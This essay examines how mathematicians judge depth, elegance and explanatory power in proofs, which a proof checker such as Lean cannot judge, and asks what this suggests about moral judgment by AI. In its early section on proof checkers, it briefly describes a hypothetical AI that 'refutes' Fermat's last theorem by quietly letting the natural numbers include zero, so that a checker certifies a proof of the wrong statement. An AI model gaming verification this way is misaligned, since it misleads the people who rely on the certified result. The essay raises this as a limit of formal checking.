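# Judging depth, elegance and significance in mathematics, and what it suggests about moral judgment by AI

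## What do mathematicians judge that a proof checker cannot?

Mathematical taste is the ability to judge which problems, definitions, theorems and proofs are worth having. Mathematicians use it when they pick a problem for a doctoral student, decide whether a correct paper belongs in a leading journal, or look for a new proof of a known theorem. Checking whether a proof is correct is a different task, which computer programs can now do. AI systems can also write proofs for those programs to check, so disputes about new results are increasingly about their worth.

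### Proofs and proof checkers

A theorem is a mathematical statement that someone has proved. A conjecture is one that mathematicians suspect is true but nobody has proved. A proof is an argument that uses logical steps to derive a statement from earlier theorems or from accepted assumptions, called axioms.

Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is a short example. A prime is a whole number above 1 whose only divisors are 1 and itself. Take any finite list of primes, multiply them together and add 1. Dividing the new number by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so none of them divides it. But every whole number above 1 has at least one prime divisor, so some prime is missing from the list, and no finite list can contain every prime.

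That is an informal proof. It uses ordinary language and leaves small steps to the reader (here, that every number above 1 has a prime divisor). A formal proof spells out every step in an artificial language with fixed rules, so that checking it takes no understanding. Working mathematicians rarely write one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Mathematical Practice* (2026) quotes Saunders Mac Lane, who described an ordinary proof as a sketch with enough detail for a routine translation into formal language. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, estimate that this translation takes five to ten times as much work as writing the original proof.

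A proof checker is a program that verifies mechanically that each step of a formal proof follows from the rules. In the proof checker Lean, a small program called the kernel does this. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare the arrangement to cryptography, where one party produces a certificate by any means and a simple, independent verifier inspects it. The kernel checks a proof the same way whether a person, a search program or a language model found it.

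According to *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, when Lean accepts a proof, the statement follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. A user can print the list of axioms behind any theorem. Three standard ones are harmless, but "sorryAx" means that somebody left a gap. For proofs from a source that might cheat, a stricter tool compares the submitted statement with a trusted copy and checks the proof with several independently written kernels.

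A proof checker cannot confirm that a formal statement is the one people had in mind. Klowden and Tao give the example of Fermat's last theorem, which states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solution in natural numbers when *n* is greater than 2. By convention, the natural numbers here start at 1. An AI system that allowed zero could "refute" the theorem at once, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and a checker would certify the refutation. *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026) makes the general point that a formal system can verify syntax but not meaning.

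The same issue arose in November 2026, when the maintainers of Lean and of its mathematical library, Mathlib, checked an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the primes. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists the four questions behind the checks: whether the statement in Lean matches what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement and not some other, and whether it passes only by exploiting a bug in the kernel. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the maintainers declared "full confidence" in the proof. Matching the statements took human judgment, but experts can settle that kind of question by comparing definitions line by line, and they have no comparable way to judge what a theorem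 is worth.

### Correct, and worth having

The proof checker Lean will accept a proof that 48,217 + 9,356 = 57,573. A program could generate true sums like this forever, each with a formal proof, but no journal would publish one. For more than two thousand years, teachers have passed on Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. Lean shows the same two blue check marks beside both proofs because it checks only whether they are valid.

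Easy sums are not necessarily worthless, because the worth of a statement depends partly on the statements around it. In 2024 the mathematician Terence Tao drew up thousands of simple laws that an operation on two elements might obey, such as giving the same result in either order. Each one "by itself is a boring object", Tao told Quanta Magazine in *Mathematical Beauty, Truth and Proof in the Age of AI*. He then asked which laws imply which others. More than 50 participants settled nearly all of the 22 million possible implications within a couple of months, and the work opened questions that would not otherwise have seemed interesting.

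The prizes mathematicians award also suggest that they value more than truth. Atle Selberg won the Fields Medal, the discipline's highest honour, partly for an elementary proof of the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer among larger numbers. Others had proved the theorem decades earlier with more advanced methods, so it was already known to be true.

A proof checker can judge even less about definitions, because a definition is neither true nor false. Lean can confirm only that it is well formed. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis recalls a favourite theorem whose proof was "shockingly easy". The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding definitions that made it simple to state. Other mathematicians took up those definitions rather than the theorem. Bessis agrees with the Fields medallist William Thurston, who wrote that "the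 product of mathematics is clarity and understanding."

A correct proof can be useful even if nobody can read it, though *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) argues that such a proof has no earthly use. For a century, as Pagel (2026) notes in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, mathematicians have proved theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis. *The Industrialization of Noise* replies that these results were valid all along with their condition attached. They were, but nobody can rely on their conclusions until someone proves the hypothesis, and an unreadable proof would do that as well as a readable one.

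*Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) argues that formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to serve its purpose in mathematics. It is easy to accept that formal correctness isn't sufficient. The claim that it isn't necessary is more contentious, because mathematicians usually take evidence that an argument can't be formalised as a sign that it has failed.

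### Four kinds of praise

Mathematicians may praise a piece of work for any of four qualities, and a result can have one without the others.

Mathematicians can judge that a problem is significant before anyone has solved it. In 2024, when the Riemann hypothesis was still unproved, Quanta Magazine's *‘Sensational’ Proof Delivers New Insights Into Prime Numbers* called it arguably the most important open question in mathematics, because a proof would give much firmer knowledge of how the primes are distributed and would imply many other results. This judgment had little to do with doubt about the answer, since Pagel observes that almost nobody thought the hypothesis was false.

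*This theorem is deep.* A deep result involves much more than its statement suggests or connects distant parts of mathematics, though philosophers dispute the exact meaning. Carl Jacobi's theorem on sums of four squares is a good candidate. It gives the number of ways to write a positive whole number *n* as a sum of four squares, counting different orders and signs separately. The number is always 8 times the sum of the divisors of *n* that 4 does not divide. For *n* = 2, those divisors are 1 and 2, so there are 8 × 3 = 24 ways. A child could check small cases, but Jacobi first proved the rule with elliptic integrals, which belong to calculus and seem unrelated to counting squares.

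Mathematicians judge whether a proof explains why a theorem is true, as well as showing that it is true. The geometer Gregory Brumfiel made this judgment in a book about real closed fields, which are number systems that share the algebraic properties of the real numbers. The transfer principle is a powerful shortcut in this area, because a suitable statement proved for the real numbers by any method also holds in every such system. Brumfiel had no doubt that the shortcut was valid, but he refused to use it. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he wrote that proofs of this sort "may logically prove a result but they do not explain it", except for the real numbers themselves.

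Mathematicians judge whether a proof is elegant, which a proof checker cannot do. For example, there is an elegant proof that 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, cannot cover a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners removed. Those corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain, but each domino covers one of each. A computer could prove the same result by trying every arrangement and recording each failure. A checker would accept either proof, but hardly anyone would call the search elegant. Klowden and Tao note that AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, produced solutions to problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad that passed formal verification but contained redundant or inexplicable steps.

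People who rate mathematics can distinguish between different reasons for finding a problem uninteresting. *A Matter of Interest* (2025) gave raters of competition-style problems a list of such reasons, including that the result seems irrelevant to other areas, that the ideas are too standard, that the solution is not elegant and that the statement is contrived. Any one of these could apply to a problem without the others.

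### Unverifiable evaluation

All four are cases of unverifiable evaluation, meaning a judgment of worth that no agreed procedure can show to be right. Anyone could write a program that scores theorems for depth, but no one has a way to show that the scores are right without relying on somebody's taste.

Finding an error can settle a dispute over whether a proof is correct, but not one over whether a method is elegant. In 2011 Edward Nelson announced a proof that the Peano axioms, the standard assumptions of arithmetic, contradict themselves. His claim was far outside the mainstream, but the dispute ended when others found a subtle flaw in the argument and Nelson accepted it. An example of the second kind of dispute is Isaac Newton's complaint that the algebraic methods displacing classical geometry were "so tedious and entangled as to produce nausea".

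Much recent progress in AI has come from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. A proof checker supplies that reward automatically for proofs. Klowden and Tao point out that the softer parts of mathematics, such as the motivation for pursuing a result, are harder to verify and so harder to train this way.

A proof checker cannot test a judgment of worth, so people rely on indirect evidence, mainly agreement among judges, agreement across cultures and periods, successful prediction, and later usefulness.

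Suppose twenty number theorists separately rank the same fifty theorems and their lists nearly match. Chance and personal whim would explain this poorly, so the judges are evidently responding to something in common. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) finds that evaluators largely agree on which theorems are interesting. But the twenty may have read the same textbooks and trained in the same few departments, so their agreement could come from their schooling. Disagreement would not prove that there is nothing to get right, since some of the judges may be worse at judging.

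Agreement across cultures and periods would help with the schooling problem, provided the groups were separate. Two thousand years of admiration for Euclid is weaker evidence than it seems, because generations learned what a good proof is from Euclid's own book. If traditions with no contact settled on the same favourites, that would be much better evidence that the judgment doesn't depend on local custom. The judgment could still depend on features that all human minds share, such as a limited working memory.

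Forecasting which theorems mathematicians will select shows that their choices follow a pattern, and *What makes a theorem interesting?* reports that the pattern is detectable before anyone has used the result. But this doesn't show that the choices are good. Forecasting what a theorem will later make possible is more demanding, because the outcome depends only partly on the judges' opinions. Both kinds of forecast must be made before the outcome is known, which is hard to ensure with a language model because it may have memorized which results became famous.

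Later usefulness comes closest to an outside test of these judgments. If an idea keeps turning up in proofs of other theorems, or in physics, then it was fruitful, whatever anyone first thought of it. *The Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes entire theories that grew out of attempts to solve that one problem. But an idea that gets more attention tends to find more uses. Mathematicians worked on the hypothesis for over a century because their predecessors had called it important, and nobody knows what the same effort would have yielded elsewhere. Usefulness to other theorems also counts for little unless those theorems are worth having, and deciding that takes the same kind of judgment. Nor does usefulness measure elegance, since an elegant proof may lead to no further results.

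### Moral facts and the interest of taste

Moral judgment has no checker either, and philosophers disagree about whether there is anything for one to check. Robust moral realism holds that moral facts are independent of anyone's attitudes and can't be reduced to natural facts, such as those studied in biology or psychology. On this view, cruelty for fun would be wrong even if everybody approved of it, and its wrongness is something beyond the pain it causes. On response-dependent views, being wrong is a matter of how suitable judges would respond, much as being funny is arguably a matter of amusing people with a decent sense of humour. These views allow for moral truths, but the truths depend on the judges. Expressivists hold that someone who calls cruelty wrong is voicing disapproval or a commitment, not describing a fact. Error theorists hold that the speaker does mean to describe a fact,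 but that no such facts exist, so the claim is false.

Each position has a counterpart in mathematics. Depth might be a property a theorem has regardless of what anyone thinks, or it might consist in how trained mathematicians respond to the theorem. "Deep" might instead be a word people use to express admiration, or depth might be an illusion.

That parallel is one reason to look at mathematical taste when asking whether AI could find moral truths. A system that excels at proofs has had a checker to learn from, but it would have none in ethics. Mathematicians also judge taste without a checker, and their judgments have left a long written record, with results that people can follow up decades later. Mathematics also makes it easier to separate disagreements about value from disagreements about fact. In most moral disputes, people who disagree about what is right often disagree about the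 facts too, such as whether a policy will reduce poverty. Two mathematicians can agree on exactly what a theorem states, and that it is true, and still disagree about whether it was worth proving.

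## Is depth a property of theorems or of our understanding of them?

In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), the number theorist G. H. Hardy tried to say what separates a serious theorem from a curiosity. One of his curiosities was that 153, 370, 371 and 407 are the only numbers greater than 1 that equal the sum of the cubes of their digits (for example, 1³ + 5³ + 3³ = 153). This is mildly amusing, but it depends on the convention of writing numbers in base ten and leads to no further mathematics.

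Hardy thought that a serious theorem connects significant ideas, and that a significant idea needs both generality and depth. A general idea turns up in many mathematical constructions and helps to prove theorems of different kinds. Hardy found depth harder to define. He pictured mathematical ideas arranged in layers, with links within each layer and to the layers above and below, and the lower an idea lay, the deeper it was. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes uses ideas near the surface, but estimating how many primes there are below a large number requires much deeper ones.

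The picture leaves open what the layers are. If they belong to mathematics itself, a theorem has its depth whether or not anyone has proved it. If they only reflect the order in which people happened to build the subject, a new proof could make a deep theorem shallow. Eight years after Hardy's book, two mathematicians found a new proof of one of his examples.

### The prime number theorem without complex analysis

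The prime number theorem states that the number of primes up to *x* is close to *x*/log *x*, where log is the natural logarithm, and the ratio of the two approaches 1 as *x* grows. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, and the formula gives about 72,382, which is 8% too low. At a billion, it is about 5% too low.

Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin independently proved the prime number theorem in 1896. They used complex analysis, the calculus of functions whose inputs and outputs are complex numbers. The zeta function, ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, connects complex analysis to the primes because Leonhard Euler had rewritten it as a product with one factor for each prime. The theorem follows from the fact that this function is never zero where the real part of *s* is 1.

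Hardy took this detour as the sign of depth because, according to Davis (2015) in *Current issue of Philosophia Mathematica devoted to mathematical depth*, the proof uses "the most powerful methods of the modern theory of functions". In a 1921 lecture in Copenhagen, Hardy had said that an elementary proof would show that the subject did not hang together as mathematicians supposed, and that they would have to rewrite the theory.

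Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős found one in 1948. "Elementary" here means only that the proof avoids complex analysis, and it is not easy. It starts from a formula of Selberg's:

Σ (log *p*)² + Σ (log *p*)(log *q*) = 2*x* log *x* + an error of at most a constant times *x*.

The first sum runs over primes *p* up to *x*, and the second over pairs of primes whose product is at most *x*. Either sum alone is hard to estimate precisely, but their total grows very regularly. The rest of the proof uses this regularity to show that the primes can't stay denser or sparser than the theorem predicts.

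Hardy had died the year before, and Davis says we can only speculate whether he would have changed his mind. Nobody had to rewrite the theory. Number theorists kept using the zeta function, and some have argued that the older proof is still more interesting. Number theorists also kept calling the theorem deep, although Hardy's stated reason for doing so no longer held.

### Where the depth might lie

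In April 2014, mathematicians, historians and philosophers met at the University of California, Irvine, to ask whether the notion of depth is useful for understanding mathematics. The organisers encouraged speakers to bring examples of mathematics they considered deep, or not deep (McNulty 2014, *Mathematical Depth Workshop, UC-Irvine, April 11th and 12th*). Papers from the workshop filled an issue of *Philosophia Mathematica* in 2015.

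*On the Depth of Szemerédi's Theorem* (Arana 2014) examines a theorem that Timothy Gowers has explained as a game. A player picks as many numbers as possible between 1 and 10,000 without picking five that are evenly spaced, such as 101, 1103, 2105, 3107 and 4109. Endre Szemerédi proved in 1975 that for any length *k* and any fraction δ, however small, there is a number *N* such that every choice of at least δ*N* numbers from 1 to *N* contains *k* evenly spaced ones. Even a player who picks 0.1% of the numbers will therefore lose if the range is large enough. Mathematicians widely call the theorem deep, and Arana sorts their reasons into four views.

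On the "genetic" view, a theorem is deep if sufficiently talented people proved it. Paul Raff and Doron Zeilberger, for example, cite the four Fields medallists who contributed significantly to Szemerédi's theorem. But great mathematicians prove minor results too. The genetic view also implies that the elementary proof of the prime number theorem could only have raised the theorem's standing, whatever the proof contained.

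"Evidentialist" views locate a theorem's depth in its proof, as Hardy did. The number theorist Daniel Shanks considered a theorem deep if its proof takes a great deal of work, whether because it is long, complicated or difficult, or because it draws on branches of mathematics that seem irrelevant. He could therefore keep calling the prime number theorem deep after 1948, because the elementary proof avoided complex analysis but still took a great deal of work. Arana objects that Shanks has lumped different things together. Hillel Furstenberg's proof that there are infinitely many primes uses topology but is short enough for undergraduates. Szemerédi's own proof of his theorem is so laborious that he supplied a flow chart, yet it stays within combinatorics, the field the theorem belongs to.

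If a theorem is deep only when all its proofs are laborious, then, as Arana warned, its depth would vanish if somebody found an easy one. Mathematicians have found simpler proofs of both theorems. Donald Newman's 1980 proof of the prime number theorem takes a few pages and uses only modest complex analysis. *A Simple Combinatorial Proof of Szemerédi's Theorem via Three Levels of Infinities* (Jin, 2023) is 27 pages long, and its proof is hardly easy, but it is simple by the standards of this theorem. Neither theorem lost its reputation. The editorial introduction to Jin's paper still calls Szemerédi's theorem a cornerstone of its field, and attributes its status partly to the number of different proofs it has.

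That remark fits a more promising evidentialist idea, which Arana takes from Terence Tao. In *A Quantitative Ergodic Theory Proof of Szemerédi's Theorem*, Tao counts four essentially different proofs of the theorem, which use combinatorics, Fourier analysis, hypergraph theory and ergodic theory (the study of how systems behave in the long run). Together they work like a Rosetta Stone, in that a mathematician who understands one can carry part of that understanding into another field. If a theorem is deep because its proofs connect fields in this way, Selberg and Erdős either made the prime number theorem deeper or showed that it was deeper than Hardy knew. But the idea needs a way to tell when two proofs are really different, and nobody has a good one.

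"Consequentialist" views measure depth by what follows from a theorem or from its proof. Ben Green and Tao, for example, used Szemerédi's theorem to show that the primes contain evenly spaced runs of any length. A new proof doesn't remove a theorem's consequences, so on this view the prime number theorem remains deep. But every theorem has endless trivial consequences, so only the important ones can count, and opinions about importance change. For example, results about conic sections filled nineteenth-century textbooks, and algebraic geometry has since absorbed them.

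Arana calls the last view "cosmological", from the Greek word for order. On this view, a theorem is deep if it finds serious structure where the premises seemed to contain little. Szemerédi's theorem, for example, assumes only that a set is not too thin. The prime number theorem also fits, since the primes look erratic one by one yet follow a simple law in bulk. This view best explains why that theorem's reputation survived the elementary proof of 1948, because it doesn't involve proofs.

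Depth is hard to define precisely as a property of theorems. One possible definition is that a theorem is deep when its conclusion expresses far more order than its premise. Andrew Wiles and others proved that every elliptic curve with rational coefficients (a type of cubic equation) comes from a modular form (a highly symmetric function). An older theorem goes in the other direction, attaching elliptic curves to modular forms. Arana argues that both theorems are surely deep, but that elliptic curves and modular forms can't each be far more orderly than the other.

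Jeremy Gray, a historian and another of the contributors, traces the mathematical use of "deep" to Carl Friedrich Gauss's number theory and the mathematicians who followed him. In *On the depth of Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*, Cheng and McLarty (2026) describe deep mathematics in Gray's sense as hidden and explanatory, and as revealing a structure that forces people to reorganise what they know. French mathematicians of the time cared more about solving particular problems and used the word less, so the vocabulary, at least, varied from place to place.

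*Mathematics and 'Depth'* (Michel, 2024) gives an example from that tradition. An ordinary whole number breaks into primes in only one way. Among numbers of the form *a* + *b*√−5, however, 6 has two essentially different factorisations, 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). Ernst Kummer introduced "ideal" prime factors, defined by what they divide, and so restored unique factorisation in systems where it had failed. Hardy's remark that number theory "hangs together" belongs to the same tradition. Defenders of this structural idea of depth can argue that the zeta function still organises the theory of primes, even though one central theorem can be proved without it.

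John Stillwell separates historical depth (the accumulated effort of generations) from foundational depth (how much later mathematics a theorem supports) and logical depth (roughly, the length and difficulty of its shortest or only known proof). Only logical depth could have fallen in 1948. According to Marc Lange, one proof of a theorem can be deeper than another because it gives a deeper answer to why the theorem holds. The two proofs of the prime number theorem may then differ in depth, and the theorem itself need not have a single depth. Alasdair Urquhart, after surveying what mathematicians have said, concludes that depth is relative to an audience and a historical context. On that view, Hardy's 1940 judgment would have been right for his readers at the time.

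The editors did not choose between these accounts. According to Cheng and McLarty's summary, their *Afterword to Special Issue on Mathematical Depth* (Ernst, Heis and colleagues, 2015) lists five promising signs of depth: connecting apparently separate fields, borrowing from outside a theorem's own field, finding order in chaos, organising or explaining, and transforming a field or opening a new one. The editors conclude that there are several ways of being deep and that theorems are often deep in some of these ways but not others. They also know of no deep theorem that shows none of the five signs. This is weak support for the list, since it is hard to think of any admired theorem that shows none of them.

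Later lists of criteria for depth vary with the example. *On the depth of Gödel's incompleteness theorem* (2020) explains that theorem's depth by its influence, fruitfulness and unity. For Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Cheng and McLarty drop influence as redundant and add difficulty, originality and explanatory power. They also distinguish the depth of a proof from the depth of its theorem, because Fermat's Last Theorem has few consequences of its own.

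### Depth as a guide to axioms

Penelope Maddy, one of the editors, had already given depth a larger role. Most of mathematics can be derived from the axioms of set theory, but the standard list, ZFC, can neither prove nor refute some statements. The best known is the continuum hypothesis, which says that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. Set theorists therefore consider new axioms and need a reason for accepting one.

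Maddy's book *Defending the Axioms* (2011) argues that the reason to accept an axiom lies in the mathematics it makes possible. In Marshall's interview with her, *the stuff of proof*, she gives the example of measurable cardinals, a kind of extremely large infinite set. The axiom that they exist leads to deep mathematics and, as far as anyone can tell, blocks none. Someone who believes in an independent world of sets could object that measurable cardinals might still not exist. That would be a fair objection in physics, but Maddy thinks it is a bad one in mathematics, and she gives up the kind of realism that invites it. She thinks set theory is objective because of "the entirely palpable facts of mathematical depth", a phrase Incurvati and Smith quote in their review of the book.

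Maddy thinks it matters little whether one says that sets exist. Leng explains in *Critical Review of Penelope Maddy, Defending the Axioms* that one can say either that sets are simply the things set theory describes or that set theory isn't trying to describe anything. Maddy considers both accurate ways to report the same facts about depth.

Incurvati and Smith doubt that those facts can settle which axioms to accept. They imagine a country, Fefermania, whose mathematicians prize unexpected connections and fruitful ideas just as ours do. But its specialists in foundations prefer the weakest axioms that suffice, and regard larger set theories as a game. The value of depth does not show that they are wrong. Set theorists might also do deep work if they abandoned the search for one true universe of sets and studied many, including some in which the continuum hypothesis holds. Leng agrees with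 much of the book but is also less confident that depth will single out one correct concept of set.

These objections show that people could agree on every fact about depth and still choose different axioms, which leaves it possible that depth is objective. Tiles, reviewing *Defending the Axioms*, goes further and argues that Maddy's objectivity comes down to mathematicians' own sense of what is deep. She points out that alchemists and astrologers also felt that their disciplines were objective. The comparison is harsh but raises a real problem, because other people could check astrologers' predictions, whereas a mistaken consensus about depth might never be discovered.

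Friedman (2014), in *Math Depth/Maddy*, complained that the notion of good mathematics remained a black box. In his experience, mathematicians compare particular developments but never state general criteria. Maddy partly agrees, and told Marshall that philosophers had paid little attention to depth and that it was a little early to say whether depth is objective.

### Can anyone calculate depth?

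A formal definition would show what depth consists of. The University of Miami's announcement of a talk by Stillwell, *What Does "Depth" Mean in Math?*, raises the question of whether any existing concept in logic can define depth precisely. There are four main candidates.

One possible measure of depth is the length of a theorem's shortest proof compared with the length of its statement. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, call a version of this ratio "efficiency". They add up the lengths of the statements in each possible proof, take the smallest total, and divide it by the length of the theorem. A high ratio means that quoting one short statement saves a lot of work.

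The four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any flat map, takes one line to state, but Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by having a computer work through a very large number of cases. Cheng and McLarty describe the proof as technically massive and conceptually shallow, though nobody knows how short the theorem's shortest proof is. By contrast, Georg Cantor's proof that no list can contain every real number takes a few lines and changed how mathematicians think about infinity. Given any list, one can write down a number that differs from the first entry in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on (avoiding endings in repeated 9s).

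Another candidate is the height of the chain of results beneath a theorem, which comes closest to Hardy's layers. Barkeshli and colleagues define the depth of a statement as the smallest number of layers of deduction between it and the axioms. Their "silliest example" of growth starts with some statements, joins every pair with "and", then repeats the step on the results. Ten statements become roughly 10³² after five rounds. Each round adds a layer, but none of the new statements is worth reading. Cantor's theorem is deep, yet few layers separate it from the axioms.

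Logicians can also compare theorems by the strength of the axioms they require. In reverse mathematics, they start from a weak base system and work out which further axioms a theorem needs. Bartel van der Waerden proved in 1927 that if someone colours the whole numbers with finitely many colours, one colour will contain evenly spaced runs of every finite length. Arana reports that the mathematician Aleksandr Khinchin called this theorem deep. But *Szemerédi's Theorem*, an undated set of notes on a logic website, records that it is provable in RCA₀, the usual base system, so it needs no further axioms. Logicians have also proved the prime number theorem in a weak fragment of ordinary arithmetic, so proving it doesn't require the advanced methods that impressed Hardy. A statement can also require strong axioms and have a trivial proof. Mathematicians can't prove in ZFC that measurable cardinals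 exist, but they can prove it in one line if they add it as an axiom.

The newest candidate is compression. Yoshua Bengio and Nikolay Malkin proposed in 2024 that a good body of theorems has a short description and lies only a few steps from many other provable statements. *What makes a theorem interesting?* reports that Aksenov and colleagues, in a 2026 paper, distinguish human mathematics from the rest of formal mathematics by how well nested definitions and lemmas compress it. Nesting compresses well because the length of a fully expanded statement can grow exponentially with the number of levels.

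Definitions can also greatly shorten worthless statements. Let *A* be any theorem, let *B*₁ mean "*A* and *A*", let *B*₂ mean "*B*₁ and *B*₁", and continue to *B*₂₀. These twenty short definitions stand for a statement that repeats *A* 1,048,576 times. Another version of the idea credits a theorem for shortening the proofs of other theorems. This would rank *a* + 0 = *a* above Fermat's last theorem, because it shortens far more formal proofs. Similarly, *What makes a theorem interesting?* cites a finding from studies of Lean's library Mathlib that the number of times other results use a theorem reflects its technical utility more than its depth.

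The counterexamples themselves rely on taste, so someone who trusted one of these measures could insist that the four colour theorem is deep after all. The counterexamples also don't show whether a weighted mixture of the measures would predict mathematicians' choices better than any single one.

### Why nobody can read depth off a statement

Measures based on the shortest proof are also limited as a way to judge how deep a conjecture is before proving it. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that arithmetic is undecidable, meaning that no program can determine, for every statement in the language of arithmetic, whether it can be proved there.

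Suppose there were a computable function *f* such that every provable statement of *n* symbols had a proof of at most *f*(*n*) symbols. Given any statement, a program could count its symbols, calculate *f*(*n*), generate every string of symbols up to that length, and run a proof checker on each one. There are only finitely many such strings, so the program would finish. The statement would be provable exactly when one of the strings was a proof of it. The program would therefore decide the theory, which is impossible, so no such *f* exists.

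The argument holds however fast *f* grows. Even if *f*(*n*) is a tower of exponents *n* storeys high, some theorem of *n* symbols has no proof of length *f*(*n*) or less. A short, simple-looking statement may therefore have only enormously long proofs, and no general formula can predict this.

Once somebody has a proof, a program could in principle find the shortest one by checking every shorter string, though in practice the search would usually be hopeless. For a conjecture without a proof, we can't tell whether the search would ever end. Barkeshli and colleagues similarly note that their minimum is uncomputable over all provable mathematics but computable over the finite part that explorers have reached at a given stage. They take this as one reason why interestingness is contingent. But the length of a shortest proof in a fixed formal system is a definite number even if nobody can calculate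 it beforehand, so uncomputability does not make depth subjective. It may also still be possible to make good guesses about the conjectures that mathematicians actually pose.

### Independent of minds, or relative to what?

The boldest view is that depth is mind-independent, so a theorem would be deep or shallow even if nobody had ever thought of it. On this view, the discovery of an elementary proof in 1948 did not change the depth of the prime number theorem, because Selberg's formula was already true in 1896 and the proof was already there to find. It also follows that Hardy was right to call the theorem deep but wrong about why. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that some statements may stand out in the network of all provable statements for reasons that have nothing to do with people, but nobody has yet found a feature of that network that matches mathematicians' judgments.

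A weaker claim is that depth is relative to a body of knowledge. Cheng and McLarty observe that the proof that √2 is irrational was once profound and is now straightforward. Depth can be relative in this way and still be objective, just as a town's distance from the nearest port changes when someone builds a closer one but can still be measured by anyone. Urquhart's position is of this kind if audiences differ only in what they know. But if depth depended only on distance from current knowledge, theorems would become less deep as they entered the textbooks. The irrationality of √2 fits that pattern, but the prime number theorem still seems deep after a century in textbooks.

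The remaining claim is that depth is relative to human minds, with their small working memories and particular interests. Arana sees a danger for the cosmological view if "unexpected order" means only order that we failed to expect, because depth would then measure what we fail to see. A mind that could take in thousands of cases at a glance might find the proof of the four colour theorem as satisfying as Cantor's. Experts can also weigh the same proof differently. Cheng and McLarty give the example of number theorists who value broad unification and arithmetic geometers who want every detail to be intelligible. They still think both groups are responding to evidence about the proof, and settle on the intermediate view that depth depends partly on our interests and abilities but remains open to reasoned assessment.

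Some of these limits may not be unique to humans. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that the scale at which mathematics becomes interesting might differ by a factor of a million between a person and an AI system, which they call small compared with the combinatorial explosion of possible theorems. Any finite explorer has to ignore nearly all of those theorems, so it benefits from short statements that save a lot of work. If judgments of depth come from this need, very different minds could all make them and still disagree about which theorems are deep.

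## What makes a proof explain why a theorem is true?

The whole numbers from 1 to *n* add up to *n*(*n* + 1)/2. The first hundred, for example, add up to 100 × 101/2 = 5,050. This formula has several short proofs that anyone who knows school algebra can check. Many mathematicians and philosophers think that some of these proofs show why the formula holds and others show only that it does, but they disagree about which ones.

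### One sum, proved by induction and by pairing

A proof by mathematical induction shows that a formula holds for 1, and that whenever it holds for a number *k*, it also holds for *k* + 1. The formula must then hold for 2, 3, and so on.

For *n* = 1, the sum is 1, and the formula gives 1 × 2/2 = 1. Now suppose the first *k* numbers add up to *k*(*k* + 1)/2. Adding the next number gives

*k*(*k* + 1)/2 + (*k* + 1) = (*k* + 1)(*k* + 2)/2,

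which is what the formula gives for *k* + 1, so the proof is complete.

The other proof pairs the first number with the last. From 1 to 10, the pairs are 1 + 10, 2 + 9, 3 + 8, 4 + 7 and 5 + 6, which makes five elevens, or 55. If *n* is odd, the middle number has no partner and needs a separate calculation. Writing the list twice, once in each direction, avoids this:

*S* = 1 + 2 + … + (*n* − 1) + *n*

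*S* = *n* + (*n* − 1) + … + 2 + 1

Each column adds up to *n* + 1 and there are *n* columns, so 2*S* = *n*(*n* + 1).

Wilhelm's *Comparing Mathematical Explanations* says that people generally find the doubled list more explanatory than the induction. The induction doesn't show where the formula comes from. We have to know the formula before we start, and the algebra then confirms it. In the doubled list, *n* + 1 is the total of a column, *n* is the number of columns, and the 2 is there because we wrote the list twice.

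*Why proofs by mathematical induction are generally not explanatory* (Lange 2009) offers an argument for this verdict. Induction could just as well start at 5, where the sum is 15, and work both upwards and downwards. The downward step is as easy as the upward one, since *k*(*k* + 1)/2 − *k* = (*k* − 1)*k*/2. If the usual induction explains the formula, then the formula's truth for 1 helps explain its truth for 5. But the induction from 5 would be just as good an explanation, so the formula's truth for 5 would also help explain its truth for 1. Lange assumes explanations can't run in a circle, and concludes that neither proof explains the formula.

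The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* reports two replies. Alan Baker denies that the two inductions are equally explanatory, and Hoeltje and colleagues deny that a general truth explains its instances. In *What inductive explanations could not be*, Dougherty (2018) argues that the two inductions present the same explanation, so there is no circle.

Others think that a proof by induction does explain its theorem, as Philip Kitcher wrote in 1975. James Robert Brown thought the induction for this sum was probably more explanatory than a picture proof, because the passage from *n* to *n* + 1 best characterises the natural numbers. Lange concedes that his argument fails if 1 is prior to the other numbers, though he doubts that it is. The usual axioms of arithmetic give Brown's view some support, because they treat the first number as special, the only one that doesn't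 follow another. A fully formal version of the doubled-list proof also needs induction, because the dots in "1 + 2 + … + *n*" stand for a sum that we define by adding one term at a time.

### Four accounts of explanation

Mark Steiner proposed in 1978 that an explanatory proof depends visibly on a "characterizing property" of the thing the theorem is about. If we replace that thing with another of the same kind, we should see the theorem fail or change accordingly. Gijsbers reports that Steiner counted the doubled list as explanatory and the induction as not. For example, if we replace 1, 2, …, *n* in the doubled list with 3, 7, 11, 15, each of the four columns adds up to 18, and the sum is 4 × 18/2 = 36. With the squares 1, 4, 9, the columns add up to 10, 8 and 10, and we can see that the proof breaks down because these sums are not equal.

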